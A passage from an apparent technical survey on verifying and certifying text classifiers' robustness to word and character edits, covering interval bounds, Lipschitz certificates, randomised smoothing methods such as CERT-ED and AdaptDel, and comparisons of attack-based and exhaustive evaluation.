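IBP carries these ranges through the remaining layers and produces an upper limit on the probability of the original prediction. If this limit is no higher than the probability on the full text, no deletion raises the model's confidence. The calculation covers all the deletions from a 48-word premise without listing them. Welbl and colleagues think similar limits could pass through BERT's attention layers, but they expect difficulties because BERT has many layers and splits some words into pieces, so deleting one word can remove several vectors.

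### Lipschitz certificates

IBP has more trouble with insertions, because they lengthen the text and shift the words or characters after them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead limit how much any single edit can change the margin. A function has a Lipschitz constant G if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than G · d. Here the distance is the Levenshtein distance, so each insertion, deletion or replacement changes the margin by at most G. The number of edits that the label is certain to survive is

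certified radius = ⌊margin / G⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The program calculates this for each wrong label and keeps the smallest result.

For a character-level network with one convolutional layer, G is the product of three numbers:

- the largest change that one edit can make to the character vectors, which is either the greatest length of any vector or the greatest distance between two of them
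- the total size of the convolution's weights, added up over the positions that its filter covers
- the size of the difference between the two labels' output weights.

Suppose these are 1.0, 5 × 0.1 and 1.6, so G = 0.8. If the correct label leads a wrong label by 2.3, then 2.3/0.8 = 2.875, which rounds down to a certified radius of 2. The margin is at least 0.7 after two edits but could be −0.1 after three. If a second wrong label trails by only 1.6 but has a constant of 0.5, its radius is 3. The first wrong label therefore limits the certificate, even though it is further behind. When the division is exact, the last edit could produce a tie, so that edit counts only if the specification accepts ties.

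To multiply constants across layers, Abad Rocamora and colleagues need a distance that also works for the vectors inside the network. They use the ERP distance, in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. For vectors that encode single characters, it can equal the Levenshtein distance.

The Lipschitz certificate needs only one forward pass and took 0.01 seconds per text on AG News, compared with about 32 seconds for IBP. The paper's most accurate network had a nominal accuracy of 74.80% on this dataset. The Lipschitz certificate verified 38.80% of texts for one edit and 13.93% for two, while IBP verified 29.10% for one edit. IBP could not handle two edits because the scaled simplex does not cover insertions and deletions.

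The Lipschitz certificate is faster than IBP but not always tighter. On film reviews from IMDB, IBP verified 61.50% of texts for one edit and the Lipschitz certificate only 31.37%, even though the training favoured the Lipschitz method. The researchers had trained the networks to keep their Lipschitz constants low, and found IBP training impractical for so many possible edits.

This method cannot verify most current language models because they use a tokeniser, a program that groups neighbouring characters into tokens. Changing one character can replace one token with several, or regroup the characters around it, so verifying such a model would require a limit on how much one edit can change the token sequence. A model could instead take individual characters as input, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that transformers do poorly on character-level tasks.

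Transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant in general. Their attention scores multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so, as with x², the slope can grow without limit. Researchers working on images have either modified transformers to have a finite constant or computed a constant that holds only near one input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider it difficult to extend either approach to Levenshtein distance.

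### Tighter limits for transformers

The false alarm with two identical units disappears if the verifier tracks where each value came from. It can store the expression x for both units instead of the range 0 to 1. It then calculates x − x + 0.5 = 0.5, which is exact.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea by bounding each value between two linear functions of the input. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines or planes. For a ReLU whose input x lies between −1 and 1, for example, the output is never above (x + 1)/2 or below x/2. If the two identical units have this input range, IBP still limits the margin to between −0.5 and 1.5, while the lines narrow it to between 0 and 1.

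Attention adds products of two uncertain values. If x is at least ℓₓ and y is at least ℓᵧ, then (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear lower limit on the product:

x · y ≥ ℓᵧ x + ℓₓ y − ℓₓ ℓᵧ.

Similarly, if y is at most uᵧ, the upper limit is uᵧ x + ℓₓ y − ℓₓ uᵧ. Shi and colleagues handle softmax by bounding its exponentials, sums and divisions in turn. Each position in an attention layer depends on all the others, so tracing every limit back to the input is slow. Shi and colleagues instead carry limits forwards through attention layers and trace them backwards through the rest. On reduced models this took about 25 seconds, while tracing everything backwards took 140 to 180 seconds and gave almost the same results.

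The tested transformers had one to three layers and hidden sizes of 256 and 512, the numbers of values that a layer's parts hold for each word. The table shows results for Yelp reviews when one word vector may move some distance in any direction. The first two columns of results give the largest distance each method could certify, and the last gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changed the prediction.

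| Layers | IBP | Linear limits | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

These are averages over only ten correctly labelled reviews per model, but the differences are large. Adding a second layer reduced IBP's certified distance about 1,400-fold and the linear limits' distance about threefold. The harmful words were no closer in the deeper models, so the certified distances shrank because the limits became looser, not because the models became less robust. Shi and colleagues removed part of a standard normalisation step to make the models easier to verify. They did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

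A zonotope is another way to keep track of shared origins. It represents each value as a centre plus multiples of variables that lie between −1 and 1, and different values can use the same variables. In the false-alarm example, both units become 0.5 + 0.5e, and the e terms cancel. *PaRoT* (2020) points out that affine layers add no error to a zonotope, but that zonotopes can take much more computation than boxes. The number of variables can also grow during the calculation, so verifiers occasionally remove some to save time, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers and synonym substitutions in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021).

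Methods that give tighter bounds are usually slower. In one image experiment in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds, was about 8 times slower than zonotopes and 9.5 times slower than boxes.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the limits on products. They observe that there are two possible planes for the upper limit and two for the lower, and that Shi and colleagues always use the same one in each case. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and y = 1 − x, then x · y is never more than 0.25. The two upper planes give limits of x and 1 − x, and either can reach 1, which is no better than IBP. But any weighted average of two valid upper limits is also valid, and the equally weighted average of x and 1 − x is always 0.5. Liu and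 colleagues let an optimiser choose the weights for all the products in the network, and stop as soon as the lower limit on the margin rises above zero.

They tested transformers with one, two, three and six layers and a hidden size of 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The advantage over Shi and colleagues' method grew with depth. The certified distances were about the same with one layer, but up to 3.6 times as large with six layers and up to 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. Each test allowed only one word vector to change. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

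*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by replacing a selected mechanism in the model with a short symbolic program. It then proves properties of the resulting circuit over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify unmodified GPT-2. For much larger models, methods such as *CluCERT* obtain certificates by sampling altered texts instead of bounding the network's internal values.

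### Training a model to be verifiable

IBP proves very little about ordinarily trained models. Jia and colleagues' ordinary film-review network had a verified accuracy of 0.1%, and training on randomly altered reviews raised this only to 0.3%. Ordinary training doesn't discourage large weights whose effects cancel on real texts, and IBP can't account for the cancellation.

Ordinary word vectors contribute to the problem because they can place synonyms far apart, which makes the starting region large. When Huang and colleagues switched to vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, IBP verified up to 33.2% more examples. Low verified accuracy on an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that the model is fragile.

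Verifiable training adds the limits to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = (1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · worst-case loss.

The worst-case loss, like the final test, sets the correct label's logit to its lower limit and the other logits to their upper limits. In the "good plot" example, the ordinary logits of 1.3 and 0 give a loss of 0.24, and the worst-case logits of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.64. With κ = 0.8, the value Jia and colleagues used for film reviews, the combined loss is 0.56. Training can reduce it by making the model more robust or the limits tighter, and both raise verified accuracy. Welbl and colleagues use a similar penalty, based on how far the upper limit on the correct label's probability exceeds that probability on the full text.

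Training usually has to start with small regions and enlarge them gradually. When Jia and colleagues used full-sized boxes from the start, verified accuracy on development reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 62.5% to 43.7% for an LSTM. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

The price is lower nominal accuracy, as these results for synonyms and deleted words show.

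| Model and allowed changes | Nominal, ordinary → verifiable | Verified, ordinary → verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, IMDB, synonyms | 89% → 81% | 0.1% → 74.2% |
| Jia and colleagues, SNLI, synonyms | 83% → 79% | 2.3% → 72.7% |
| Welbl and colleagues, SNLI, deletions | 77.22% → 75.51% | 2.83% → 18.36% |
| Welbl and colleagues, MNLI, deletions | 60.00% → 44.95% | 7.77% → 17.44% |

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the loss of nominal accuracy ranged from 1.9 points for typos in AG News to 5.6 points for typos in SST. The MNLI model lost the most, more than half of its margin over chance.

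The IMDB network scored only 86% on the reviews it had trained on, which was lower than the ordinary network's score on new reviews, so its problem was not overfitting. Making the IMDB network deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter limits might.

IBP can sometimes certify a model that performs long calculations if the model was trained for verifiability. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between. IBP certified all 1,000 test sequences. However, these sequences had at most ten words, and on film reviews the LSTM's verified accuracy was 63.0%, about 11 points below the convolutional network's.

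A model can also become verifiable because its output barely depends on its input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues added a penalty on the Lipschitz constant while training a classifier on SST-2. Without the penalty, one version had 89.0% nominal accuracy and 0.0% verified accuracy for one edit. With the strongest penalty, it had 56.2% and 55.7%, but it gave almost every text the same label. A classifier that always gives the same label would score 55.7% on both measures. Dividing each layer by its Lipschitz constant instead gave a more useful classifier, with 62.8% nominal accuracy but only 7.3% verified accuracy.

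The deletion specification has a similar loophole. A model that is given only the hypothesis cannot become more confident when words are deleted from the premise, so it satisfies the specification on every example. The hypothesis-only model that scored 61.6% on SNLI would therefore also have a verified accuracy of 61.6%, more than three times that of Welbl and colleagues' best model. An evaluator should report the verified accuracy of such baselines next to that of the model being tested.

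## What bandit methods and randomised smoothing can guarantee

Random sampling needs only a model's outputs, so it works on language models that are far too large for deterministic proofs. An evaluator can estimate how often a model fails by testing it on randomly altered texts, but this can miss rare failures. Sampling copies of the original text with most of the words hidden can support a guarantee that covers every change within a budget, but only for a model that takes a vote over such copies.

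### Plain random testing

The simplest method draws m members of the perturbation set at random and checks each one. If c of the M members are counterexamples, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − c/M)^m.

Deleting words from a 20-word text can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions. If only one violates the specification, 512 random draws have about a 0.05% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 3.1 million draws, three times as many runs as the exhaustive oracle, because random draws repeat some versions. But if 1% of the versions violate the specification, 512 draws have a 99.4% chance of including a violation.

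Suppose 512 draws reveal no violation. Solving (1 − s)^512 = 0.05 gives s = 0.58%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.58% of the versions are counterexamples. Up to about 6,100 versions of this text could still be counterexamples. The input counts towards adversarial accuracy, as it would after any other unsuccessful search.

The results also depend on how the program draws versions. If every subset of words is equally likely to be deleted, a typical draw deletes about ten of the 20 words. Only 1,351 versions have three or fewer deletions, and 512 draws will on average include less than one of them. An evaluator who cares about versions with few deletions should first pick the number of words to delete at random and then pick which words to delete.

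One advantage of random testing over greedy and beam search is that a misleading score can't steer it away from a failure. In the four-word example where a beam of width 2 missed the pair A and B, each random draw has a 1 in 11 chance of finding that pair.

### How Anchors uses a bandit

Bandit methods are named after slot machines, where a gambler tries to find the best of several machines, or arms, with unknown payouts in as few pulls as possible. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses this idea to explain individual predictions. An anchor is a rule that lists some words of a text. As long as those words stay in place, the model's prediction almost always stays the same, however the other words change. For example, when an LSTM labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, the words "not" and "bad" form an anchor.

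To test a rule, the program keeps its words fixed and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar vectors. The rule's precision is the probability that the model's prediction stays the same on such a variant. Its coverage is the probability that the rule's words are all present in a variant drawn without fixing them. The program looks for the rule with the largest coverage whose precision is at least 95%, and it allows a 5% chance of being wrong about the precision. It takes these steps:

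1. Start with the empty rule, which fixes no words.
2. Extend each current rule by one more word from the text. Drop any candidate whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Treat the remaining candidates as arms, and use a bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB to keep the ten with the highest precision.
4. If the lower confidence limit on a kept rule's precision is above 95%, the rule is an anchor. Remember the anchor with the largest coverage.
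5. Return to step 2 until no candidates are left.

This is a beam search of width 10 in which the program has to estimate each candidate's score by sampling. KL-LUCB decides how many samples each candidate gets. If the model kept its prediction on a share p of n variants, the confidence limits are the smallest and largest values of q that satisfy

n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ β.

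The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how surprising an observed share p would be if the true share were q. The threshold β is larger when the user wants more confidence. With 90 unchanged predictions in 100 trials and β = 3, the limits are about 0.81 and 0.96.

To find the single best rule, KL-LUCB repeatedly samples one variant for the rule with the highest observed precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper limit. It stops when the second rule's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the first rule's lower limit. It avoids most of the computation by no longer sampling rules that already look poor. The version that keeps ten rules separates them from the rest in a similar way.

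If a chosen rule's limits are on either side of 95%, such as 81% and 96%, the program keeps sampling until it can decide. Ribeiro and colleagues note that separating two nearly equal rules can take a very large number of samples. Generating their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

### What high precision leaves open

KL-LUCB guarantees that, with high probability, the rules it keeps are nearly as precise as the best candidates in that round. But like any beam search, Anchors can drop words that work well only in combination.

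The guarantee for the final rule concerns its precision, and 95% precision allows many counterexamples. The SST sentence with the most possible typos has 21,116 versions with up to two of them. If precision is measured by sampling these versions uniformly, 95% precision would still allow the model to fail on 1,055 of them. Even 99.9% precision would allow 21 failures, while robust accuracy allows none.

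Anchors favours similar words instead of drawing substitutes uniformly. If the model's failures involve unlikely substitutes, the precision can therefore stay above 95% even when far more than 5% of the variants are counterexamples. The rule also covers only variants that keep the anchor's words, which an attacker can change.

A bandit that looks for failures instead of stable rules has a similar weakness. It is good at comparing averages, but a rare counterexample hardly affects an average. Suppose each arm is a position in the text, and the goal is to find the position where a change most often flips the label. If one position has a single harmful variant among 10,000, then 100 random trials will find it only 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, the position looks safe and the bandit uses its remaining trials elsewhere.

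The precision guarantee also holds only for the distribution the program samples from. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tables of personal and financial data, with three models for each. Average precision on test data ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and two of the nine averages were below the 95% target. The lowest was for a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. That network's anchors applied to an average of only 1.1% of the test cases.

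High precision can even be a sign of a bad model. A system that answers questions about photographs was given a picture of a dog and asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" It answered "dog", and the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". The system gave the same answer to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" Welbl and colleagues test for this under-sensitivity, but it would satisfy a specification that requires an unchanged answer.

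### FormatSpread and the worst prompt format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) use a bandit to compare prompt formats in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Their program, FormatSpread, measures how much a language model's accuracy depends on details such as capital letters, colons and spacing, which don't change what the prompt means. Each format is an arm, and each pull runs the model on some test examples in that format.

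FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling, a bandit method that keeps a probability distribution for each prompt format's accuracy. To find the best format, the program draws a value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest value and updates that format's distribution. To find the worst, it tests the format with the lowest value instead. It reports the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats it found. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight language model from 2023, the difference was up to 76 percentage points.

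A large difference shows that the model is sensitive to formatting, but a small one could mean that the program never tried the worst format. Choosing the most extreme of many noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate the difference, so an evaluator should test the two chosen formats again on new examples.

Robust accuracy can be lower than accuracy in the worst format. Suppose a model scores 80% in each of two formats and gets no example wrong in both. Its accuracy in the worst format is 80%, but it answers only 60% of the examples correctly in both formats. If the perturbation set consists of these two formats, its robust accuracy is 60%.

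### Deriving a certificate from masked copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, called the base model. The new classifier runs the base model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) develops a version for images that hides most of the pixels in each copy. On handwritten digits, this method kept 45 of 784 pixels in each copy and classified about 97% of the images correctly. For at least half of the test images, no change to eight or fewer pixels could alter the label.

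The same argument works for text if the program masks words instead of pixels. Suppose a text has n words and each copy shows k of them, chosen at random, with a mask in place of the others. Let p(x) be the share of all such copies that the base model gives the winning label. An attacker then replaces up to d words, which turns x into x′. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose the same k positions in both texts. If none of the changed words is among them, the two masked copies are identical, so the base model gives them the same label.
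2. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the positions, and C(n − d, k) of them avoid all d changed words.
3. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k).
4. In the worst case, the winning label loses all of those votes, so p(x′) ≥ p(x) − Δ.

If p(x) > 0.5 + Δ, the winning label still has more than half of the votes after the attack, so the prediction can't change.

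For a 20-word text with two visible words and two changed words,

Δ = 1 − C(18, 2)/C(20, 2) = 1 − 153/190 ≈ 0.195.

The label needs more than 69.5% of the votes. The table shows the share needed for other budgets.

| Changed words | 2 of 20 words visible | 5 of 20 words visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 78.4% | Impossible |
| 4 | 86.8% | Impossible |
| 5 | 94.7% | Impossible |
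| 6 | Impossible | Impossible |

For one changed word, Δ = k/n, so the program must mask more than half of the words to certify anything. Heavier masking lowers Δ but makes the text harder to classify, so developers usually train the base model on masked texts.

The certificate covers every possible replacement word, not just synonyms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more than 400 billion ways to replace two words in a 20-word text. The program runs the model only on masked copies of the original text, so it doesn't need to test any of these replacements. Plain random testing samples from the perturbation set and can miss the worst case, whereas the smoothing proof covers it by assuming that the attacker wins every vote a changed word could affect.

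With more than two labels, the winner may not need half of the votes. Levine and Feizi also give the condition

p₁ − Δ > p₂ + Δ,

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. With Δ = 0.195, a label with 60% of the votes fails the first test, but it passes this one if the runner-up has only 10%. The program then needs confidence limits on several vote shares at once, which makes each limit looser.

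### Where the chance of error comes from

A 20-word text with two visible words has only 190 masked copies. The program can run them all and calculate the vote share exactly, which makes the certificate free of sampling error. A 200-word text with 20 visible words has about 1.6 × 10²⁷ copies, so the program has to sample some and use a lower confidence limit on the vote share. It certifies the text if

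lower limit on p(x) > 0.5 + Δ.

Suppose 3,000 of 4,000 sampled copies of the 200-word text receive the label "positive". The observed share is 75%, and the 95% lower limit is about 73.8%. Certifying the label against two changed words requires a lower limit of 69.0%, and three changed words require 77.2%, so the program certifies two changes. If it had sampled only 100 copies and 75 had been positive, the lower limit would have been about 67%, too low to certify two changes.

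At 95% confidence, up to 5% of the lower limits may be too high, or about 50 in a test set of 1,000 texts. Most of these errors are harmless, because a limit can be slightly too high without any attack succeeding. Still, verified accuracy from smoothing is not a strict lower bound on robust accuracy, unlike verified accuracy from a sound deterministic verifier. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in all 1,000 limits together can allow each an error rate of 0.005%. In the example with 3,000 votes, this lowers the limit only to about 72%, and the text keeps its certificate for two changes.

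Sampling can cause a further error when people use the model. Levine and Feizi point out that the certificate covers the label that would win a vote over all possible copies, while a deployed model votes over a sample. If an attack leaves the correct label with 51% of the full vote, a two-label model that samples 1,000 copies will be wrong about a quarter of the time. Their model therefore gives no answer when the sampled vote is too close.

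The certificate applies to the voting model, not to the base model run once on the whole text. An evaluator who certifies the voting model must also measure its nominal and adversarial accuracy, instead of using the base model's scores.

### Synonyms and masked words

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, certify models against synonym swaps, and they allow every word to change at once. Their program makes each copy by replacing every word with a random member of a group of up to 100 related words. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the program draws from the synonym's group instead, so the certificate depends on how much the two groups overlap. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the group of word i and the group of any of its synonyms, as a share of the group's size. For a text of L words,

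Δ = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L,

and the winner must lead the runner-up by more than 2Δ.

If ten words each have an overlap of 0.95, Δ is 0.40 and the winner needs a lead of more than 80 percentage points. With an overlap of 0.90, Δ is 0.65 and no lead is large enough. But many overlaps are equal to 1. If a chain of synonyms links fewer than 100 words, they all share the same group, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. The method can therefore certify long reviews in which every word may change.

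On IMDB film reviews, a convolutional network reached a verified accuracy of 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' IBP training with the same synonyms. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 24.92% and 14.00%. The method also works with BERT, which reached 87.35% on IMDB. A separate, ordinary BERT model without voting fell from a nominal accuracy of 91% to 20.1% under a TextFooler attack.

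Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the groups. With at most 20 words in each group, the convolutional network had a nominal accuracy of 88.47% and a verified accuracy of 65.58%. With a limit of 1,000, the copies differed so much from the original that nominal accuracy fell to 67.54% and verified accuracy to 65.13%. Ye and colleagues found that verified accuracy was highest with a limit of 100.

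RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2023) masks words as in the derivation above, and its guarantee covers replacement by any word. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank texts. *MaskPure* (2024), which presents a related method, reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News falls from 96.2% to 91.1% as the masking rate rises from 40% to 90%, while the median number of certified word changes rises from one to five.

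The result at 40% cannot be a sound certificate, because a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies and the base model could mislabel all of them. *MaskPure* also lists a median of one certified change for its own method at a masking rate of 10%, where the changed word would be visible in 90% of the copies.

*MaskPure* also uses an approximation that weakens its guarantee. An attacker can take votes from the winning label only on copies that originally voted for it, so the loss is at most βΔ, where β is the label's vote share among the copies that show a changed word. Nobody knows β in advance, because it depends on which words the attacker chooses, so the paper follows RanMASK and uses the label's overall vote share instead.

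An evaluator who wants a guarantee should use β = 1, because the attacker may choose the words that matter most. Suppose a label has 75% of the votes on the 20-word text with two visible words, and the attacker may change three words. With β = 0.75, the lower bound on the label's share is 53.7%, so the text passes. But if every copy that shows at least one of the three chosen words votes for the label, β is 1 and the share can fall to 46.6%.

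### Insertions, deletions and reordering

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness to reordering, insertion and deletion as well as synonym swaps, by adding random noise to the word vectors and shuffling their order. Each certificate uses 100,000 samples per text and has 99.9% confidence. With the least noise, BERT's verified accuracy on IMDB was 89.6% for synonym swaps, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion.

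Two of these scores are at least as high as the ordinary model's nominal accuracy of 91.5%, or within a fraction of a point of it. This is consistent with the fixed order of the scores, because the certificates belong to a different model and cover only 500 texts, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The scores also don't refer to a fixed number of edits. Verified accuracy falls as the required certified region grows, eventually to zero.

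The certificates measure changes by how far the word vectors and their positions move, so they are hard to convert into numbers of edits. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) shows this difficulty for deletions. Suppose a 20-word text completely fills the model's input and an attacker deletes the first word. The other 19 words each move one place, and the empty slot moves 19 places to the end, for a total movement of 38. Even with a unanimous vote, Text-CRS can certify a total of at most 20. It therefore can't cover every possible single deletion, though it may cover one near the end of the text, where fewer words move.

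CERT-ED instead makes its copies by deleting each word with a fixed probability, and this covers insertions, deletions and replacements together. If an attacker inserts a word and the program happens to delete it, the resulting copy could also have come from the original text. When r edits are allowed and the deletion probability is D, the program removes every affected word with a probability of at least Dʳ. Setting Δ = 1 − Dʳ in the condition p₁ − Δ > p₂ + Δ and solving for r gives the certified radius:

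r = ⌊log_D(1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2)⌋.

With vote shares of 90% and 10%, the logarithm is 4.8 and the radius is 4 when D = 0.9. When D = 0.5, the logarithm is 0.7 and the radius is 0.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested this voting model, CERT-ED, on RoBERTa. With 90% of the words deleted from IMDB reviews, its nominal accuracy was 88.26% and its median certified radius was two edits. RanMASK, with 90% of the words masked, had an accuracy of 86.87% and also a median radius of two, but its certificate covers only replacements. CERT-ED was about three times as fast on average because its copies are shorter.

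How much deletion a model can tolerate depends on the task. With 99% of the words deleted, accuracy on emails from the SpamAssassin dataset was 84.19%, and the median radius was 25 edits. On AG News, where the average text has only 38 words, the same deletion rate reduced accuracy to 25.05%, about the same as guessing among four labels.

### AdaptDel's longer certificates

*AdaptDel* builds on this by deleting a larger share of the words from longer texts. In its main IMDB experiment, the deletion rate is the larger of 90% and

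1 − 23/(number of words).

The program therefore keeps about 23 words on average from both a 230-word review and a 460-word review, deleting 90% of the first and 95% of the second. An insertion or deletion changes the text's length and hence the deletion rate, and the proof has to allow for both changes. A variant called AdaptDel+ uses training data to choose, for each range of text lengths, the number of words to keep that gives the largest certified radius.

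The table gives nominal accuracy followed by the mean certified radius, in word edits. A text that the model mislabels counts as having a radius of zero.

| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five star ratings | 69.25% | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.48% | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
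| LUN, unreliable news | 99.16% | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

These certificates use 4,000 copies of each text and a 95% confidence level, and the predictions use another 1,000 copies. Certifying an IMDB review took an average of 2.9 seconds with AdaptDel, 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK.

*AdaptDel* reports a gain of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that a typical certificate covers. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because allowing one more edit multiplies the number of covered texts by a million or more. On SpamAssassin, the increase corresponds to a rise in the mean radius from about 5 edits to 12. On Yelp, at least half of the reviews received no certificate for even one edit.

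A mean radius also differs from verified accuracy. If half the texts have a radius of 10 and the rest have 0, the mean is 5, but verified accuracy for a budget of one edit is only 50%. To compare AdaptDel with other methods, an evaluator should choose a budget and count the correctly labelled texts whose radius is at least that large.

Certificates for arbitrary edits also cover edits that change the correct label. If a voting model labels "The acting is good" as positive with a certified radius of 1, it must also label "The acting is not good" as positive. Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that a single adjective can decide the sentiment of a text, while detecting fake news usually depends on features spread across the whole article. A large radius is therefore easier to justify for long news articles and emails than for short reviews.

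## How the scores disagree on the same models

Several research groups have scored the same models in more than one way, and the scores sometimes differ by more than 40 percentage points. A wide gap between adversarial and verified accuracy can come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and exhaustive search over small perturbation sets has found clear cases of both.

### Counterexamples that the attack missed

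Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks in four ways. Ordinary training used only the original texts, and data augmentation added randomly altered ones. Adversarial training added the most damaging texts that HotFlip could find, and verifiable training used the IBP worst-case loss. The tests allowed up to three typos or three synonym swaps in SST sentences, and up to two typos in AG News texts. The table lists, in order, nominal accuracy, adversarial accuracy under HotFlip and robust accuracy from the exhaustive oracle.

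| Training | SST, typos | AG News, typos | SST, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8%, 36.5%, 10.3% | 89.5%, 75.4%, 65.1% | 84.8%, 71.3%, 69.8% |
| Data augmentation | 79.8%, 37.8%, 13.7% | 88.4%, 77.5%, 72.0% | 85.4%, 72.7%, 71.6% |
| Adversarial | 79.0%, 74.9%, 25.8% | 90.5%, 85.5%, 81.6% | 85.0%, 76.8%, 74.6% |
| Verifiable | 74.2%, 73.1%, 73.1% | 87.6%, 87.1%, 87.1% | 81.7%, 77.2%, 76.5% |

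On SST typos, the adversarially trained model scored 74.9% under HotFlip, but its robust accuracy was 25.8%. For about 890 of the 1,821 test sentences, HotFlip found no combination of up to three typos that changes the predicted label, although one exists. Anyone who had run only HotFlip would have concluded that adversarial training had almost solved the problem and lowered nominal accuracy by just 0.8 points.

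The verifiably trained model scored 73.1% under both HotFlip and the oracle. Under HotFlip, it scored 1.8 points lower than the adversarially trained model, a difference that could easily be due to the choice of test sentences. Under the oracle, it scored 47.3 points higher.

The obvious suspect is that the adversarially trained model had practised against the attack that later tested it. The table allows a check, because it shows what share of the breakable inputs HotFlip managed to break:

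share found = (nominal − adversarial) / (nominal − robust).

For SST typos, HotFlip found 62% of the breakable inputs of the ordinary model but only 8% of those of the adversarially trained model. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 10.3% to 25.8%, but it also made HotFlip miss most of the remaining failures. On AG News, adversarial training removed most of the failures, and the share HotFlip found hardly changed, from 58% to 56%. Training on the evaluation attack can therefore make that attack unreliable as a test, but not always.

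Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared HotFlip with an exhaustive check. They also tested their own training method, A3T, which searches some kinds of change, using either HotFlip or full enumeration, and covers the others with interval bounds. These are their results for a character-level model on SST-2, where the tests allowed one inserted character and one keyboard typo.

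| Training | Nominal | HotFlip | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0% | 51.0% | 24.4% |
| Random augmentation | 74.5% | 57.0% | 33.8% |
| HotFlip augmentation | 76.1% | 70.4% | 33.4% |
| A3T with HotFlip | 72.4% | 66.3% | 44.7% |
| A3T with enumeration | 71.6% | 65.0% | 55.2% |

The model trained on HotFlip's examples has the highest HotFlip score but the second-lowest robust accuracy. Its 13.4-point HotFlip lead over random augmentation disappears under the exhaustive oracle. A3T with enumeration was also trained using the kind of search that later tested it, but this can't inflate its score because an exhaustive check doesn't miss any allowed perturbations.

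When the tests allowed a deleted character or a swapped pair instead of an insertion, HotFlip augmentation also scored higher than A3T with enumeration under HotFlip and lower under the oracle. Across these three tests, HotFlip found 49% to 75% of the ordinary model's breakable inputs, but only 13% to 25% of the breakable inputs of the model trained on HotFlip examples. On AG News the share again fell only slightly, by five to eight points.

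Huang and colleagues cite the size of the perturbation set as another cause, since the gap between HotFlip and the oracle was much larger for SST typos than for SST synonyms, which have far smaller sets. However, the adversarially trained model's gap was only 3.9 points on AG News, compared with 2.2 for synonyms, even though the AG News sets are up to 50 times as large.

Experiments with single edits give another reason to doubt that size alone matters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained character-level classifiers, allowed one insertion, deletion or replacement, and scored each model with Charmer, IBP, the exhaustive oracle and LipsLev, their own Lipschitz certificate. The table shows one version of the classifier for each dataset, with figures averaged over three training runs and measured on up to 1,000 texts, or 50 for Fake-News.

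| Dataset | Nominal | Charmer | Oracle | IBP | LipsLev |
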